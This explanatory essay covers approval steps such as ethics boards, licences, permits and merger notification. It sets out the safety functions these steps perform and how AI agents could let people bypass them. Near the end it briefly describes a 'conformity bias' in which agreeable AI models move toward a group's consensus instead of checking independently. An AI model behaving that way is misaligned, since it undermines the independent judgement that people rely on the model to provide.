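# Approval steps as safety checks, and what is lost when AI agents let people act without them

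## What approval steps are and what makes people obey them

An approval step is a point at which someone must get another party's consent before acting. A medical researcher asks an ethics board before giving volunteers an experimental drug, a doctor obtains a licence before treating patients, and a builder waits for a permit before pouring a foundation. The party that can give or refuse the consent is the gatekeeper. Approval steps fall into four main kinds, according to what the gatekeeper examines:

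- In ethics review, a board examines a project: what the researchers plan to do, to whom, and at what risk.
- For a licence, a professional body examines a person's competence, usually on entry to the profession, and then leaves that person free to take on case after case without asking again.
- For a permit, a public office examines a place or an activity, such as a house on a particular plot or a factory's discharge into a particular river.
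- In product approval, a regulator examines a thing. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug or an artificial heart valve.

A single project can go through several of these steps. For example, the surgeons testing a new heart valve hold licences, an ethics board has approved their study, and the manufacturer will later submit the results to the FDA.

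All four are forms of prior approval, meaning control before the act. The main alternative is liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. The threat of a lawsuit is meant to make people careful. Liability can replace approval for some harms, but as the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1998) points out in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, people without the wealth to cover damages have too little incentive to take care.

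An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email, code and websites. Someone who once needed a programmer, a recruiter and a statistician to run a study on strangers can hand much of that work to an agent. Whether this weakens approval steps depends on why people obeyed them.

### Legal duty and practical dependence

People seek approval partly because a statute or regulation requires it and sets a penalty for ignoring it. They also depend in practice on others, such as laboratories, suppliers, funders or professionals, who will not help without approval. A drug company that skipped ethics review would break the law and would also struggle to find a hospital willing to enrol patients. Federal law may not require a graduate student to get review for a privately funded questionnaire, but the student may still be unable to run it without review because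 the university insists on it.

In *Gatekeepers*, the classic account of this kind of control, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they could have prevented but neither commit nor chiefly profit from. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the familiar case, and employers who hire workers without legal status are another. Kraakman's gatekeepers are private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Suppose a company wants to sell shares using false accounts and needs an auditor to sign them. The auditor, who would be liable for signing, looks at the books and refuses, and the fraud stalls before any public official has heard of it.

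The method works only while the wrongdoer cannot get around the auditor. Frank Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), notes that scholars have never quite agreed on what the word "gatekeeper" covers, and describes Kraakman's "gate" as the certification the wrongdoing needs to proceed. He also cites Donald Langevoort's 1985 suggestion that new technology could give companies other ways of raising capital and so end the investment banker's role as gatekeeper. The method also fails when gatekeepers have no reason to refuse. Partnoy's own complaint was that banks, auditors and law firms earn their fees from the companies they vouch for, and that in a growing number of cases they had failed to uncover fraud.

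In research on human subjects, two parties share the job that Kraakman's auditor does alone. A board judges the project, and funders, universities and journals withhold their help until the board approves it. The word "gatekeeper" fits the board best because it makes the decision, but much of its power comes from the institutions that withhold their help.

In Kraakman's account, someone has to refuse. Harry Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) describes a protection that relies only on an act being difficult. Surden calls this a "latent structural constraint", meaning a difficulty that arises from the state of technology and happens to keep people from doing something unwanted. (A fence is an explicit structural constraint, because somebody built it for the purpose.) The main example is paper court records, which were open to the public and often contained social security numbers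 and financial details. To find these details, a stranger had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did, so although no law hid the information, it was safe in practice until courts put searchable documents on public websites.

Surden distinguishes this sort of barrier from a law. Almost anyone can break a law and risk the consequences. On the standard economic view, the deterrent is the chance of detection, times the chance of conviction, times the penalty. If one offence in ten is detected and half of those lead to conviction, a $10,000 fine has an expected cost of only $500. A structural barrier stops the act beforehand. Surden compares a speed limit with a car whose computer prevents it from exceeding 100 miles an hour. Approval steps can work in either way. For a person working alone and out of sight, a legal duty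 to seek approval amounts to an expected penalty, and perhaps a small one. The duty is much harder to ignore if the person needs access to a hospital and the hospital refuses it without approval.

Anything that makes the act easier or less expensive removes the protection such barriers provide, often abruptly. Surden compares this to repealing a law without legislative debate. Policymakers may not know what they have lost, because a barrier that works attracts no attention. For the same reason, the lack of a law protecting an interest does not show that anyone decided to leave it unprotected. In 2007, Surden gave the expense of secretly sequencing someone's DNA as an example of a fragile barrier.

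But Surden adds that difficulty also blocks harmless and useful conduct. The paper archive slowed down historians as well as identity thieves. Removing the barrier therefore brings society some benefit, and a new rule can target the harm more narrowly than the old difficulty did.

Dependence in research was never complete, either. In 1929 the German doctor Werner Forssmann pushed a catheter into his own heart through a vein in his arm and recorded it on an X-ray, although his superior had told him not to. He needed little more than a catheter and the hospital's X-ray machine. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) tell the story as a success in *Science Is the Thing*, a critique of ethics boards, because the work founded cardiac catheterisation and won a Nobel Prize. They have little doubt that a modern board would have objected. Forssmann's case is easier to defend than most because he was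 risking only himself.

### How the institutional review board came about

The ethics board that US law requires is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Other countries usually call it a research ethics committee. *Protecting Research Volunteers*, a guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services, begins its history with the 1946 trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. That trial produced the Nuremberg Code, a set of ethical guidelines for research on people.

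American medicine had its own cases. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthesiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research*, the article examined 22 studies by respected investigators and found improprieties in every one, including missing consent and added risk to participants. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* reports that Beecher also reviewed 100 consecutive articles published in a single leading journal in 1964 and found 12 that raised serious ethical concerns.

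The syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama, moved Congress to act. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of poor African American men to see what untreated syphilis does. The doctors did not tell the infected men that they had the disease, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. The study ran until 1972, when the journalist Jean Heller exposed it in a newspaper story.

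Tuskegee is evidence against relying heavily on practical dependence. The study needed a great deal of cooperation over forty years from government doctors, the Tuskegee Institute and medical journals. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* stresses that the study was not secret, since the researchers published updates while it was under way. Many people could have withheld their help, but for decades too few did so to stop it.

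Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which gave institutions a financial reason to insist on review. The Act required any body applying for a federal health department grant or contract for research on people to set up an IRB, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named the principles that boards still apply: respect for persons, beneficence (protecting people from harm and weighing risks against benefits) and justice in who bears the burdens of research. In 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation called the Common Rule. They revised it in 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services and 19 other departments or agencies follow one version or the other.

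### The steps of a review

A researcher first sends the board a protocol, the written plan of the study, with related documents such as the consent form. The board has at least five members. The FDA's version of the rules (*Institutional Review Boards*, eCFR, 1981) requires at least one member with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly non-scientific concerns, and one with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but take no other part in the review.

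The board's members ask whether the study minimizes risks to participants, whether people will get enough information to decide whether to join, and whether the researchers are choosing participants fairly rather than taking whoever is easiest to recruit or manipulate. They can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it. If they reject it, they must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond.

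How much scrutiny a study gets depends on its risk. Regulators call a risk minimal if it is no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A study with more than minimal risk must go to a meeting attended by a majority of the board, including a non-scientist, and be approved by a majority of those present. Certain minimal-risk studies can have expedited review, in which one experienced board member decides. Some research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt, although federal guidance advises institutions not to let investigators decide whether their own research qualifies.

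Once the board approves a study, the researcher can start enrolling people, but the board stays involved. Researchers must report unexpected problems and get approval before changing the plan, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate danger to participants. Boards review the riskier studies again at least once a year and can suspend or withdraw approval. GAO counted about 2,300 such boards in the United States.

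### Whom the rules reach

The legal duty to get approval from an institutional review board (IRB) is narrower than university routine suggests. The Common Rule, set out in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), applies to research on people that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. "Research" means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so experimenting on others for a private purpose may not legally count as research. The rule also excludes journalism and oral history about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and national security work. Agencies enforce it mainly through funding. They may support a covered study only if the institution certifies that an IRB has approved it, and nobody may start the work before then.

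The FDA's rule applies according to the product being tested, regardless of who funds the research. A clinical trial that needs the agency's clearance may not begin without IRB approval. The agency may also disregard data from an unreviewed study when a company applies to sell the product, which could make an expensive trial worthless. The law thus relies on practical dependence, because the company needs the FDA's acceptance more than it fears a fine.

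Outside these two areas, institutions themselves require review. Most academic institutions apply the federal rules to every study of people on campus, according to *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*. Morris and colleagues object that, for work without federal money, this is the institution's choice, not a legal requirement. They cite a 2006 article by Richard Shweder reporting that at least 174 institutions had accepted the government's offer not to extend the federal regulations to such work. An institution that opts out can still require review under its own policy.

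Most journals add a weaker check by asking authors to describe the ethical oversight of a study on people or explain why it needed none. This practice took time to form. In 1983, nine years after the National Research Act, a team at Johns Hopkins injected one of its own members, Henry Wagner, with a radioactive tracer and scanned his brain, shortly after doing the same to a baboon. The resulting paper in *Science* mentions neither an approved protocol nor a consent form, and Morris and colleagues think it very likely that neither existed.

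Suppose a person with private money and no institution wants to test on strangers whether an online advice programme changes their moods or spending. According to *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*, a study generally need not undergo IRB review if it involves no federal funds and no product regulated by the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency. If the person doesn't want to publish in a journal, they don't have to meet a journal's review requirements either. *An Ethics Framework for Evaluating Ownership Practices in Biomedical Citizen Science* judges that one existing project, the citizen-science genetics project PersonalPRS, is probably not subject to the Common Rule's review requirement.

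The gap has limits. FDA rules can apply to basic research with no commercial aim if it uses a regulated medical device in a way that poses significant risk, as *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* points out about brain scanners small enough to leave the hospital. The Common Rule does not override state and local protections, and the ordinary law of fraud, assault and negligence applies to everyone. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* describes two ways an outsider can get review, by working with a university or by paying a commercial board. University boards, though, are often short of staff and may decline. Paying for review is common. GAO found that independent boards, which have no tie to any body that conducts or sponsors research, handled 48 percent of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012.

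So unaffiliated people can often get approval but may have no duty to ask for it. This probably mattered little for most of the time since 1974. Anyone able to recruit hundreds of participants, build the materials and analyse the results was likely to work for a university, hospital or company, and so to depend on people who insisted on review.

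## The safety functions an approval step can perform

When someone acts without asking for approval, what society loses depends on what the approval step was doing. Turning down bad projects is only its most visible job. An approval step can protect people in at least nine ways:

- Refusal: the gatekeeper turns down a harmful proposal, and the proposer gives it up.
- Deterrence: someone with a harmful idea expects trouble from the gatekeeper and never submits it.
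- Improvement: the gatekeeper agrees on condition that the proposer makes the act safer.
- Delay: the proposer has to wait, and in the meantime someone changes their mind or new evidence arrives.
- Disinterested judgement: a person with nothing to gain from the act looks at it.
- Representation: someone speaks for people who bear third-party risk, meaning risk from an act that they neither chose nor consented to.
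- Certification: the gatekeeper checks that a person is competent, so that others don't have to.
- Record and responsibility: the proposer writes down the plan and puts a name to it.
- Stopping power: the gatekeeper can halt the act after it has begun.

A single review can do several of these at once, and any of them can fail while the others carry on.

### Refusing, deterring and improving

Refusal is the easiest safety function to observe. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes an undercover test in which investigators invented a medical device and a company to make it, then sent plans for a fake trial to three real ethics boards. Two boards rejected the trial. The reactions included "a piece of junk", according to ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials*. The third board found the trial "probably pretty safe" and approved it unanimously.

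Requiring approval can deter people from proposing harmful plans, so that some are dropped before a board has to refuse them. For example, a doctor who wants to try a risky drug on patients without telling them might drop the plan because the application form asks how the doctor will obtain consent. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, expect that in a country with no oversight, merely requiring approval would help weed out the most egregious cases. Judging the studies that remain is harder, because it involves weighing risks against benefits without an objective standard.

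Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model of drug approval. In the model, a firm knows more than the regulator about its product's quality. The firm can pay for an experiment whose result both of them see, submit the product, or withdraw it. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and accepts or rejects submitted products. A firm with favourable private information needs one successful experiment to meet the standard, and a firm with less favourable information needs two. Because experiments and applications cost money, firms with poor prospects tend to withdraw. The regulator therefore deters the worst products but cannot screen out those just below the standard, because it cannot tell them apart from products that just meet it. Higher application costs also let more bad products through, because the regulator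 treats a more expensive application as a stronger sign of quality.

If ethics review works even partly this way, a board will see few clearly unethical proposals and many borderline ones. The effect may be weaker than for drugs, because a researcher's application costs far less than a drug company's.

A board can often do more good by changing a borderline proposal than by refusing it. England's research ethics committees often query proposals but rarely refuse them. The Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees* for the year to March 2024 shows that, excluding drug trials, 70 percent of the studies that went to a full committee meeting first received a provisional opinion, which required the applicant to resolve an ethical issue or supply more information. Of 608 drug trials, the committees later approved 574 and refused 27.

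However, a required change is not always an improvement. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* covers an Italian committee that asked for revisions to about 45 percent of 822 trials between 2014 and 2018. Some requests concerned patients' consent and privacy, but others were legal or administrative and may not have affected anyone's safety. The changes described in *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* are more clearly protective. The military's board required 190 revisions before approving 134 studies, and 62 of those revisions applied the extra precautions for soldiers who volunteer, presumably because a soldier may find it hard to refuse a superior.

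### Waiting, and who gets a say

Delay can protect people even if the reviewer contributes nothing. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in Europe in the late 1950s, and by 1962 its use there had clearly caused severe birth defects. The FDA had still not approved it, so it never went on general sale in the United States, but the protection was incomplete. GAO's *Scientific Research* (1996) recounts that the manufacturer was already supplying the drug to American doctors for safety studies, and that many of the patients did not know they were in one.

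*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) treats approval as a decision about when to stop waiting. The regulator learns as evidence comes in, while political pressure to decide rises and falls. Ethics committees also make studies wait, including harmless ones, but for much shorter periods. In 2025 the median UK review took 29 days for commercial research and 28 for other research, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review*. A researcher may have second thoughts in four weeks, but new medical evidence seldom appears that quickly.

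Disinterested judgement matters because researchers want their studies to go ahead. Someone who has worked on an idea for years may honestly underrate its dangers. The encyclopedia entry *Research Ethics Committees* describes two models of a committee that the ethicist Robert Veatch set out in 1975. In the first, doctors, lawyers, scientists and clergy contribute their professional expertise. In the second, the committee resembles a jury that applies the common sense of a reasonable person, and relevant expertise often disqualifies someone from sitting on it. Real committees mix the two. In England at least a third of the members must be lay people, and on committees that review drug trials, some of those lay members must never have worked in healthcare or research.

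Lay members sometimes delay studies. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a 1984 account of one American hospital's board, which deferred 13 of 168 new protocols in a year, partly because lay members doubted whether the studies protected participants adequately. But membership rules do not guarantee independence. Coleman and Bouësseau point out that board members may be voting on the work of friends, or of senior colleagues who control their promotion. In poorer countries, a committee may also fear that a foreign sponsor will take its money elsewhere.

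Representation differs from disinterested judgement because a representative takes a side. Suppose volunteers in a trial take a live vaccine that could infect their families. The volunteers have consented, but their families have not. A reviewer with no stake in the trial might still forget about the families, so somebody needs the job of asking about them. The volunteers also need a representative early on. Once they understand the risks and agree to them, they no longer bear third-party risk in the strict sense, but researchers settle most of the plan before asking any volunteers.

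### Competence, records and the power to stop

Certification, such as a licence, covers the person rather than the individual act. A patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious cannot question the surgeon, so the patient relies on a licensing body having done so years before. Ethics boards also do some certification informally. GAO noted that members of a local board may know the abilities and reputations of the researchers who apply to it.

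Applying for approval also creates a record. Coleman and Bouësseau observe that researchers who must submit a protocol have a reason to write one. In the American system that GAO examined, an institution receiving federal research money also had to sign an "assurance", a written promise to follow the rules. The assurance specified who sat on the institution's review board. Inspectors could then compare what researchers had promised with what they did. FDA inspectors looked for a signed consent form from every participant, and in some studies they found that researchers had forged the signatures.

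A record does not prevent harm by itself, but it makes other controls work better, especially liability, because an injured person can find out who was responsible and what they had agreed to do. A record can also expose fraud. Coleman and Bouësseau mention a lawsuit over a meningitis drug trial in Nigeria, still pending in 2008, in which the plaintiffs alleged that someone had forged the documents showing ethics approval.

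The power to stop an activity that is already under way deals with dangers that nobody could have found in the plan. At the time of GAO's 1996 report, companies testing drugs had to tell the FDA about serious and unexpected reactions within ten working days, and the agency could suspend the study. The federal office overseeing health department research restricted institutions' authority to experiment on people 17 times between 1990 and mid-1995, sometimes by halting the enrolment of new participants.

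To use this power, a gatekeeper has to know what is happening and have some control over the person doing it. Either condition can fail. Officials and experts told GAO that boards' repeat reviews of running studies were typically superficial or did not happen. One researcher continued a cancer study after the FDA had suspended it.

### A worked example: 40 harmful ideas

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the researchers who answer to one board have 40 ideas in a year that would seriously harm people. Because they expect review, they drop 20 of them. They submit the other 20, along with 980 harmless proposals. The board catches 12 of the harmful proposals and lets 8 pass. It also wrongly obstructs 49 of the harmless ones.

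| | Harmful ideas | Harmless ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped before submission | 20 | unknown |
| Submitted | 20 | 980 |
| Stopped or obstructed by the board | 12 | 49 |
| Allowed to proceed | 8 | 931 |

The board's files show that it blocked or held up 61 proposals out of 1,000. An expert who sorted the harmful proposals in the files from the harmless ones would credit the board with preventing 12 harms. The existence of review prevented 32, because another 20 harmful ideas never reached the files.

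The gap changes how the board should be judged. According to its files, it obstructs about four harmless projects for every harmful one it prevents. Counting deterrence, it obstructs about three harmless projects for every two harmful ones it prevents. If the board were abolished, the number of harmful projects going ahead would rise from 8 to 40, but someone relying on the files would predict a rise to only 20.

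Refusals can increase as protection gets worse. Suppose researchers stop worrying about review and submit all 40 harmful ideas, and the board still catches 60 percent. It now stops 24, twice as many as before, which looks better in its annual report, but 16 harmful projects go ahead instead of 8.

Real files have further gaps, because a project can end without a formal refusal. At the 25 French committees in *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*, researchers withdrew 48 protocols before approval in 1994, while the committees rejected 16. In the Israeli military, a preparatory stage before the ethics board stopped 13 proposals as beyond repair between 2013 and 2015, and the board's own 19 rejections don't include them. The American hospital board of 1984 rejected nothing, but researchers abandoned 4 of the 13 protocols it had deferred. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research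 Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports no rejections among 138 applications, though researchers never resubmitted one that the committee had sent back. Some of these projects were probably dangerous, and others may have lost their funding.

### Why deterrence is hard to prove

If the researchers in the example had only 20 harmful ideas and submitted all of them, the board's files would look the same, but deterrence would have prevented nothing. A defender of review can therefore claim almost any amount of deterrence, and nobody can use the files to disprove it. A board that never refuses a proposal might be deterring all the bad ones, or it might be approving whatever it receives.

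The "unknown" in the table also matters because review may deter people from harmless and valuable projects. Anyone who counts the harmful ideas that researchers never submitted has to count these equally invisible losses too.

In 1996, GAO concluded that boards and federal agencies had deterred abuse. It relied largely on interviews, including with FDA officials, researchers and drug industry representatives who said that oversight motivated people to follow the rules. In the same passage, it conceded that "little data exist" that directly measure how well the regulations work.

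Comparing injuries before and after a country introduces review may also fail to show whether review prevents them. Coleman and Bouësseau warn that injuries could rise after a committee starts work because researchers have moved on to more serious diseases, where larger benefits justify larger risks. A convincing test needs a case where an approval step is suddenly added or removed for some people but not others, while little else changes.

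Since the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, American companies planning a merger above a certain size have had to notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. This is not quite an approval step, since the authorities do not have to consent, but it gives them the chance to object before the merger is completed. In 2001 the size threshold rose from between $10 million and $15 million to $50 million. Anticompetitive mergers remained as illegal as before, but the authorities no longer received advance notice of those below the new threshold.

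Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero and that mergers between competitors rose sharply. A general merger boom is unlikely to explain the rise, because a chart in the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) shows mergers between competitors rising relative to other newly exempt mergers after 2001. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the lighter scrutiny by attempting deals they would not have tried before. The authorities could have learned little about the number of these deals from their old case files.

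Those files understated the effect of review for another reason. Wollmann notes in the online appendix to *Stealth Consolidation* (2018) that the authorities seldom block a merger outright, because most companies facing a challenge restructure the deal instead.

The title of Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) raises the objection that more mergers between rivals do not necessarily mean more harm. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* answers this for one industry, clinics that provide dialysis, the treatment for failing kidneys. It finds that exempt mergers there almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse, as measured by patients' hospitalisation and death rates. Patients had no part in these deals, so this is a case of third-party risk. *Stealth mergers and investment outcomes* finds that investors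 in the buyers, and in the buyers' competitors, did better out of mergers that escaped notification than out of others. Competitors would gain if a merger made it easier for everyone to raise prices, but their share prices alone cannot prove that this happened.

So deterrence can be large, and researchers can measure it when an approval step is suddenly removed. Ethics boards may not deter as much, though. Companies planning a merger have lawyers who estimate the chance of a challenge, and they could lose a lot of money if they guess wrong. A researcher who abandons a dangerous study may be worried about the board or a lawsuit, or may be acting on conscience.

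### Functions that are not safety

Approval steps also serve the people who run them and the businesses that have already passed them. A step performs a safety function if removing it, while keeping the rest of the law in place, would lead to more people being injured, defrauded or having their secrets exposed. More lawsuits and worse publicity for an institution, or more competition for established firms, would not be enough.

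Suppose a town requires hairdressers to train for a year before they open a salon. If the town dropped the rule and haircuts became cheaper, with no more burns or infections than before, the rule had been protecting salon owners from competition. Or suppose a permit office charges $200 to stamp building plans that nobody reads. Without the office the town would lose revenue, and its houses would be no more dangerous. (This assumes that builders know nobody reads the plans. If they believe that someone does, the office may still be deterring them from cutting corners.)

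The test depends on an approval step's effects, whatever the motives behind it. A university that inspects its laboratories only because it fears lawsuits still protects the people who work in them. Carpenter argues that an approval process can protect larger firms even when they have not captured the agency that runs it, so an advantage for big business does not prove that the regulator has been corrupted.

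The test is also useful for single requirements, because a board may impose one condition that protects people and another that protects its employer. *Reputational Risk, Academic Freedom and Research Ethics Review* (Hedgecoe, 2015) reconstructs a case at Kingston University in London from emails and minutes released under freedom of information law. In 2004 an undergraduate wanted to interview women students who had gone into sex work. Committee members first concentrated on the interviewer's safety and suggested meeting in public places. Without that condition, the interviewer might have been in more danger, so it served safety.

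The full committee then added a condition that no interviewee could be a Kingston student. This severely restricted recruitment, and the project became a survey of what students in general thought drove others to sex work. The documents do not give the committee's reason. Hedgecoe found that the condition did not obviously protect interviewees better, but the university avoided evidence that its own students were selling sex. Its press office was uneasy even about the survey, because the story had reached newspapers in India, a big market for the university.

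A second case, at the University of Nottingham, had even less to do with protecting participants. In 2008 police arrested a master's student and an administrator over a copy of an al-Qaida training manual, which the student had downloaded from the US Justice Department's website for a dissertation. They released both men without charge six days later. The incoming vice-chancellor then asked whether the student's access to the manual had gone through the ethics committee. After a lecturer protested at the two men's treatment, the head of school had committee members review the lecturer's teaching materials. One member objected that reading lists were outside the committee's remit. Neither the reading nor the teaching involved research participants, so no participant would have been worse off without these checks.

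Hedgecoe chose the two cases because documents about them were available, and they cannot show how common such behaviour is. *The Costs of Ethics Creep* (2026) argues more generally that boards have bureaucratic incentives to impose burdens on others and to widen their own mission. The essay offers predictions for others to test and does not measure those burdens.

Some institutions have tried to separate ethics review from protecting their reputation. The University of York sends decisions that carry a high reputational risk to a special panel, apart from its local ethics committees. Mintz, a professor of education, writes in *Bureaucracy is no substitute for a values debate* that the Office for Students, England's university regulator, has told ethics committees not to consider institutional reputation or whether research conflicts with the university's values. He doubts that a committee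 can weigh benefit and harm without some reference to values. His example is a computer science department that wants to test an AI "grief companion", trained partly on a dead partner's social media posts. The study is probably legal, and it might comfort the bereaved or damage them. A committee performs a safety function when it considers that damage, even though it has to rely on values to do so, but not when it considers bad publicity.

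## Why many separate gatekeepers can be safer than one decision-maker

One careful gatekeeper can refuse a bad plan, delay it or improve it. Spreading the decision over several people adds protection against any one person's mistake. If a project goes ahead only when both a researcher and a board believe it is safe, it does harm only when both are wrong. How much this helps depends on how their decisions combine and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

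### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, had a dozen or two wild rabbits brought from England. He expected them to do little harm and provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits earlier, but their restraint made no difference because it took only one person to do it.

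Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin as an example of what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the person with the highest opinion of the act decides for everyone. If the act is harmful, that person overrates it the most. This happens in their model even though everyone wants the common good and is as likely to underrate the act as to overrate it. People who underrate it do nothing, so their errors don't offset the errors of those who overrate it.

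Suppose 20 laboratories could each release a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild species, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory estimates the value of the release. Its estimate is the true value plus a random error, and it goes ahead if the result is above zero. Call the chance that a laboratory wrongly goes ahead p, and the number of laboratories N. If their errors are independent, they all hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

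P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 20 laboratories independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to release (p = 0.05, N = 20), the probability P that at least one of them releases is about 64 percent.

The chance p that one person misjudges a harmful act depends on how harmful the act is compared with the usual size of people's errors. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where the errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of misjudging the act, and the chance that at least one person in a group of four does so is about 50 percent. Hardly anyone misjudges an obvious catastrophe, so the curse mostly affects acts whose harm is moderate or hard to see.

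People could in principle correct for the curse themselves. A laboratory that favors the release could reason that, if it is the only one, it has probably made a mistake. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four people only if it exceeds 1. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore calls it a misconception that the curse affects all decision-makers, however rational. But to make the correction, people need an idea of how many others are considering the same act and how large their errors are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do the calculation.

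Rules that take the decision away from the individual can also reduce the risk. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the laboratory with the tallest director decide, cuts it from 64 percent to 5 percent. A more practical rule is to defer to existing laws and customs, or to create a joint procedure where none exists. American microbiologists created a joint procedure in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

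An approval step is one such rule because it stops the most optimistic person from having the last word. The curse alone doesn't show that several decision-makers are better than one, because letting the tallest director decide alone works quite well. The case for a separate gatekeeper is that it can catch the director's mistakes.

### What a check adds, and what shared errors take away

Suppose each laboratory must also convince its own reviewer, who stops 80 percent of wrongful releases. Each laboratory's chance of wrongly going ahead then falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so falls from 64 percent to 18 percent.

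This assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the laboratory's. A reviewer who trained in the same field may have relied on the same faulty paper about how far mosquitoes fly. Suppose that in half the cases where a laboratory is wrong, the reviewer is wrong for the same reason and approves the release. In the other half, the reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors. The check now stops only 40 percent of wrongful releases, and the overall risk is 46 percent.

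Now suppose that expertise becomes easy to get, perhaps because AI agents supply skills that only a specialist laboratory used to have, and 1,000 groups can make the release.

| Check on each group | Risk with 20 groups | Risk with 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | nearly 100% |
| Stops 80%, independent errors | 18% | nearly 100% |
| Stops 80%, but shares half the groups' errors | 46% | nearly 100% |
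| Stops 99.6%, independent errors | 0.4% | 18% |

To hold the risk at 18 percent, the check must stop about 99.6 percent of wrongful releases. A reviewer who shares half the groups' errors cannot reach that figure, even by catching all the others.

The calculation may not hold, because the 980 new groups might be more cautious than the original 20, or less competent, and their errors might not be independent. If all 1,000 asked the same AI model whether to proceed and followed its answer, the chance that anyone acted wrongly would drop to the model's error rate, but if it wrongly told them to proceed, they would all do so at once. If the reviewers consulted that model too, they would add no protection. Using several AI models may not solve the problem if they influence one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "conformity bias" in which models trained to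 be agreeable move towards a group's apparent consensus instead of checking independently.

### Too many vetoes

One way to stop 99.6 percent of harmful proposals is to add reviewers and let any one of them block a proposal. Three independent reviewers who each stop 80 percent would together stop 99.2 percent, and four would stop 99.8 percent. But reviewers also refuse some harmless proposals. If each refuses 5 percent of them, four reviewers would together block about 19 percent.

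Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same curse also works in reverse. When any one person can block a good plan, the decision falls to whoever underestimates its value the most. By the same formula, 20 reviewers who each wrongly reject 5 percent of good plans would together block 64 percent of them. Their main example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They accept that some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would do good.

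Several people can judge a proposal without each having a veto. The table compares ways of combining the decisions of three independent reviewers, each of whom rejects 80 percent of harmful proposals and 5 percent of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful proposals stopped | Harmless proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 5% |
| Three reviewers, any of whom can refuse | 99% | 14% |
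| Three reviewers, majority decides | 90% | 0.7% |
| Three reviewers, any of whom can approve | 51% | almost none |

A majority vote of three reviewers stops more harmful proposals than one reviewer does and blocks fewer harmless ones. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that a group's majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that its members are right more often than not and their errors are independent. A majority of 15 such reviewers would stop about 99.6 percent of harmful proposals and block almost no harmless ones. But it would be very hard to find 15 people whose errors are independent, especially within one profession.

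The last row describes an applicant who can keep trying until someone agrees. In that case, adding gatekeepers makes the system less safe, because the most lenient one decides. Only one of three ethics boards approved GAO's fake trial, but a real company would have needed only one approval. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem between countries. If each nation follows its own law, the one with the most favorable view of a risky project is the most likely to allow it.

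Who votes also matters. People who thought an idea was bad may never have learned the skills to carry it out, so a vote among those able to act will lean towards enthusiasts. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a reason to include outsiders, along with the moral claim of everyone the act would affect.

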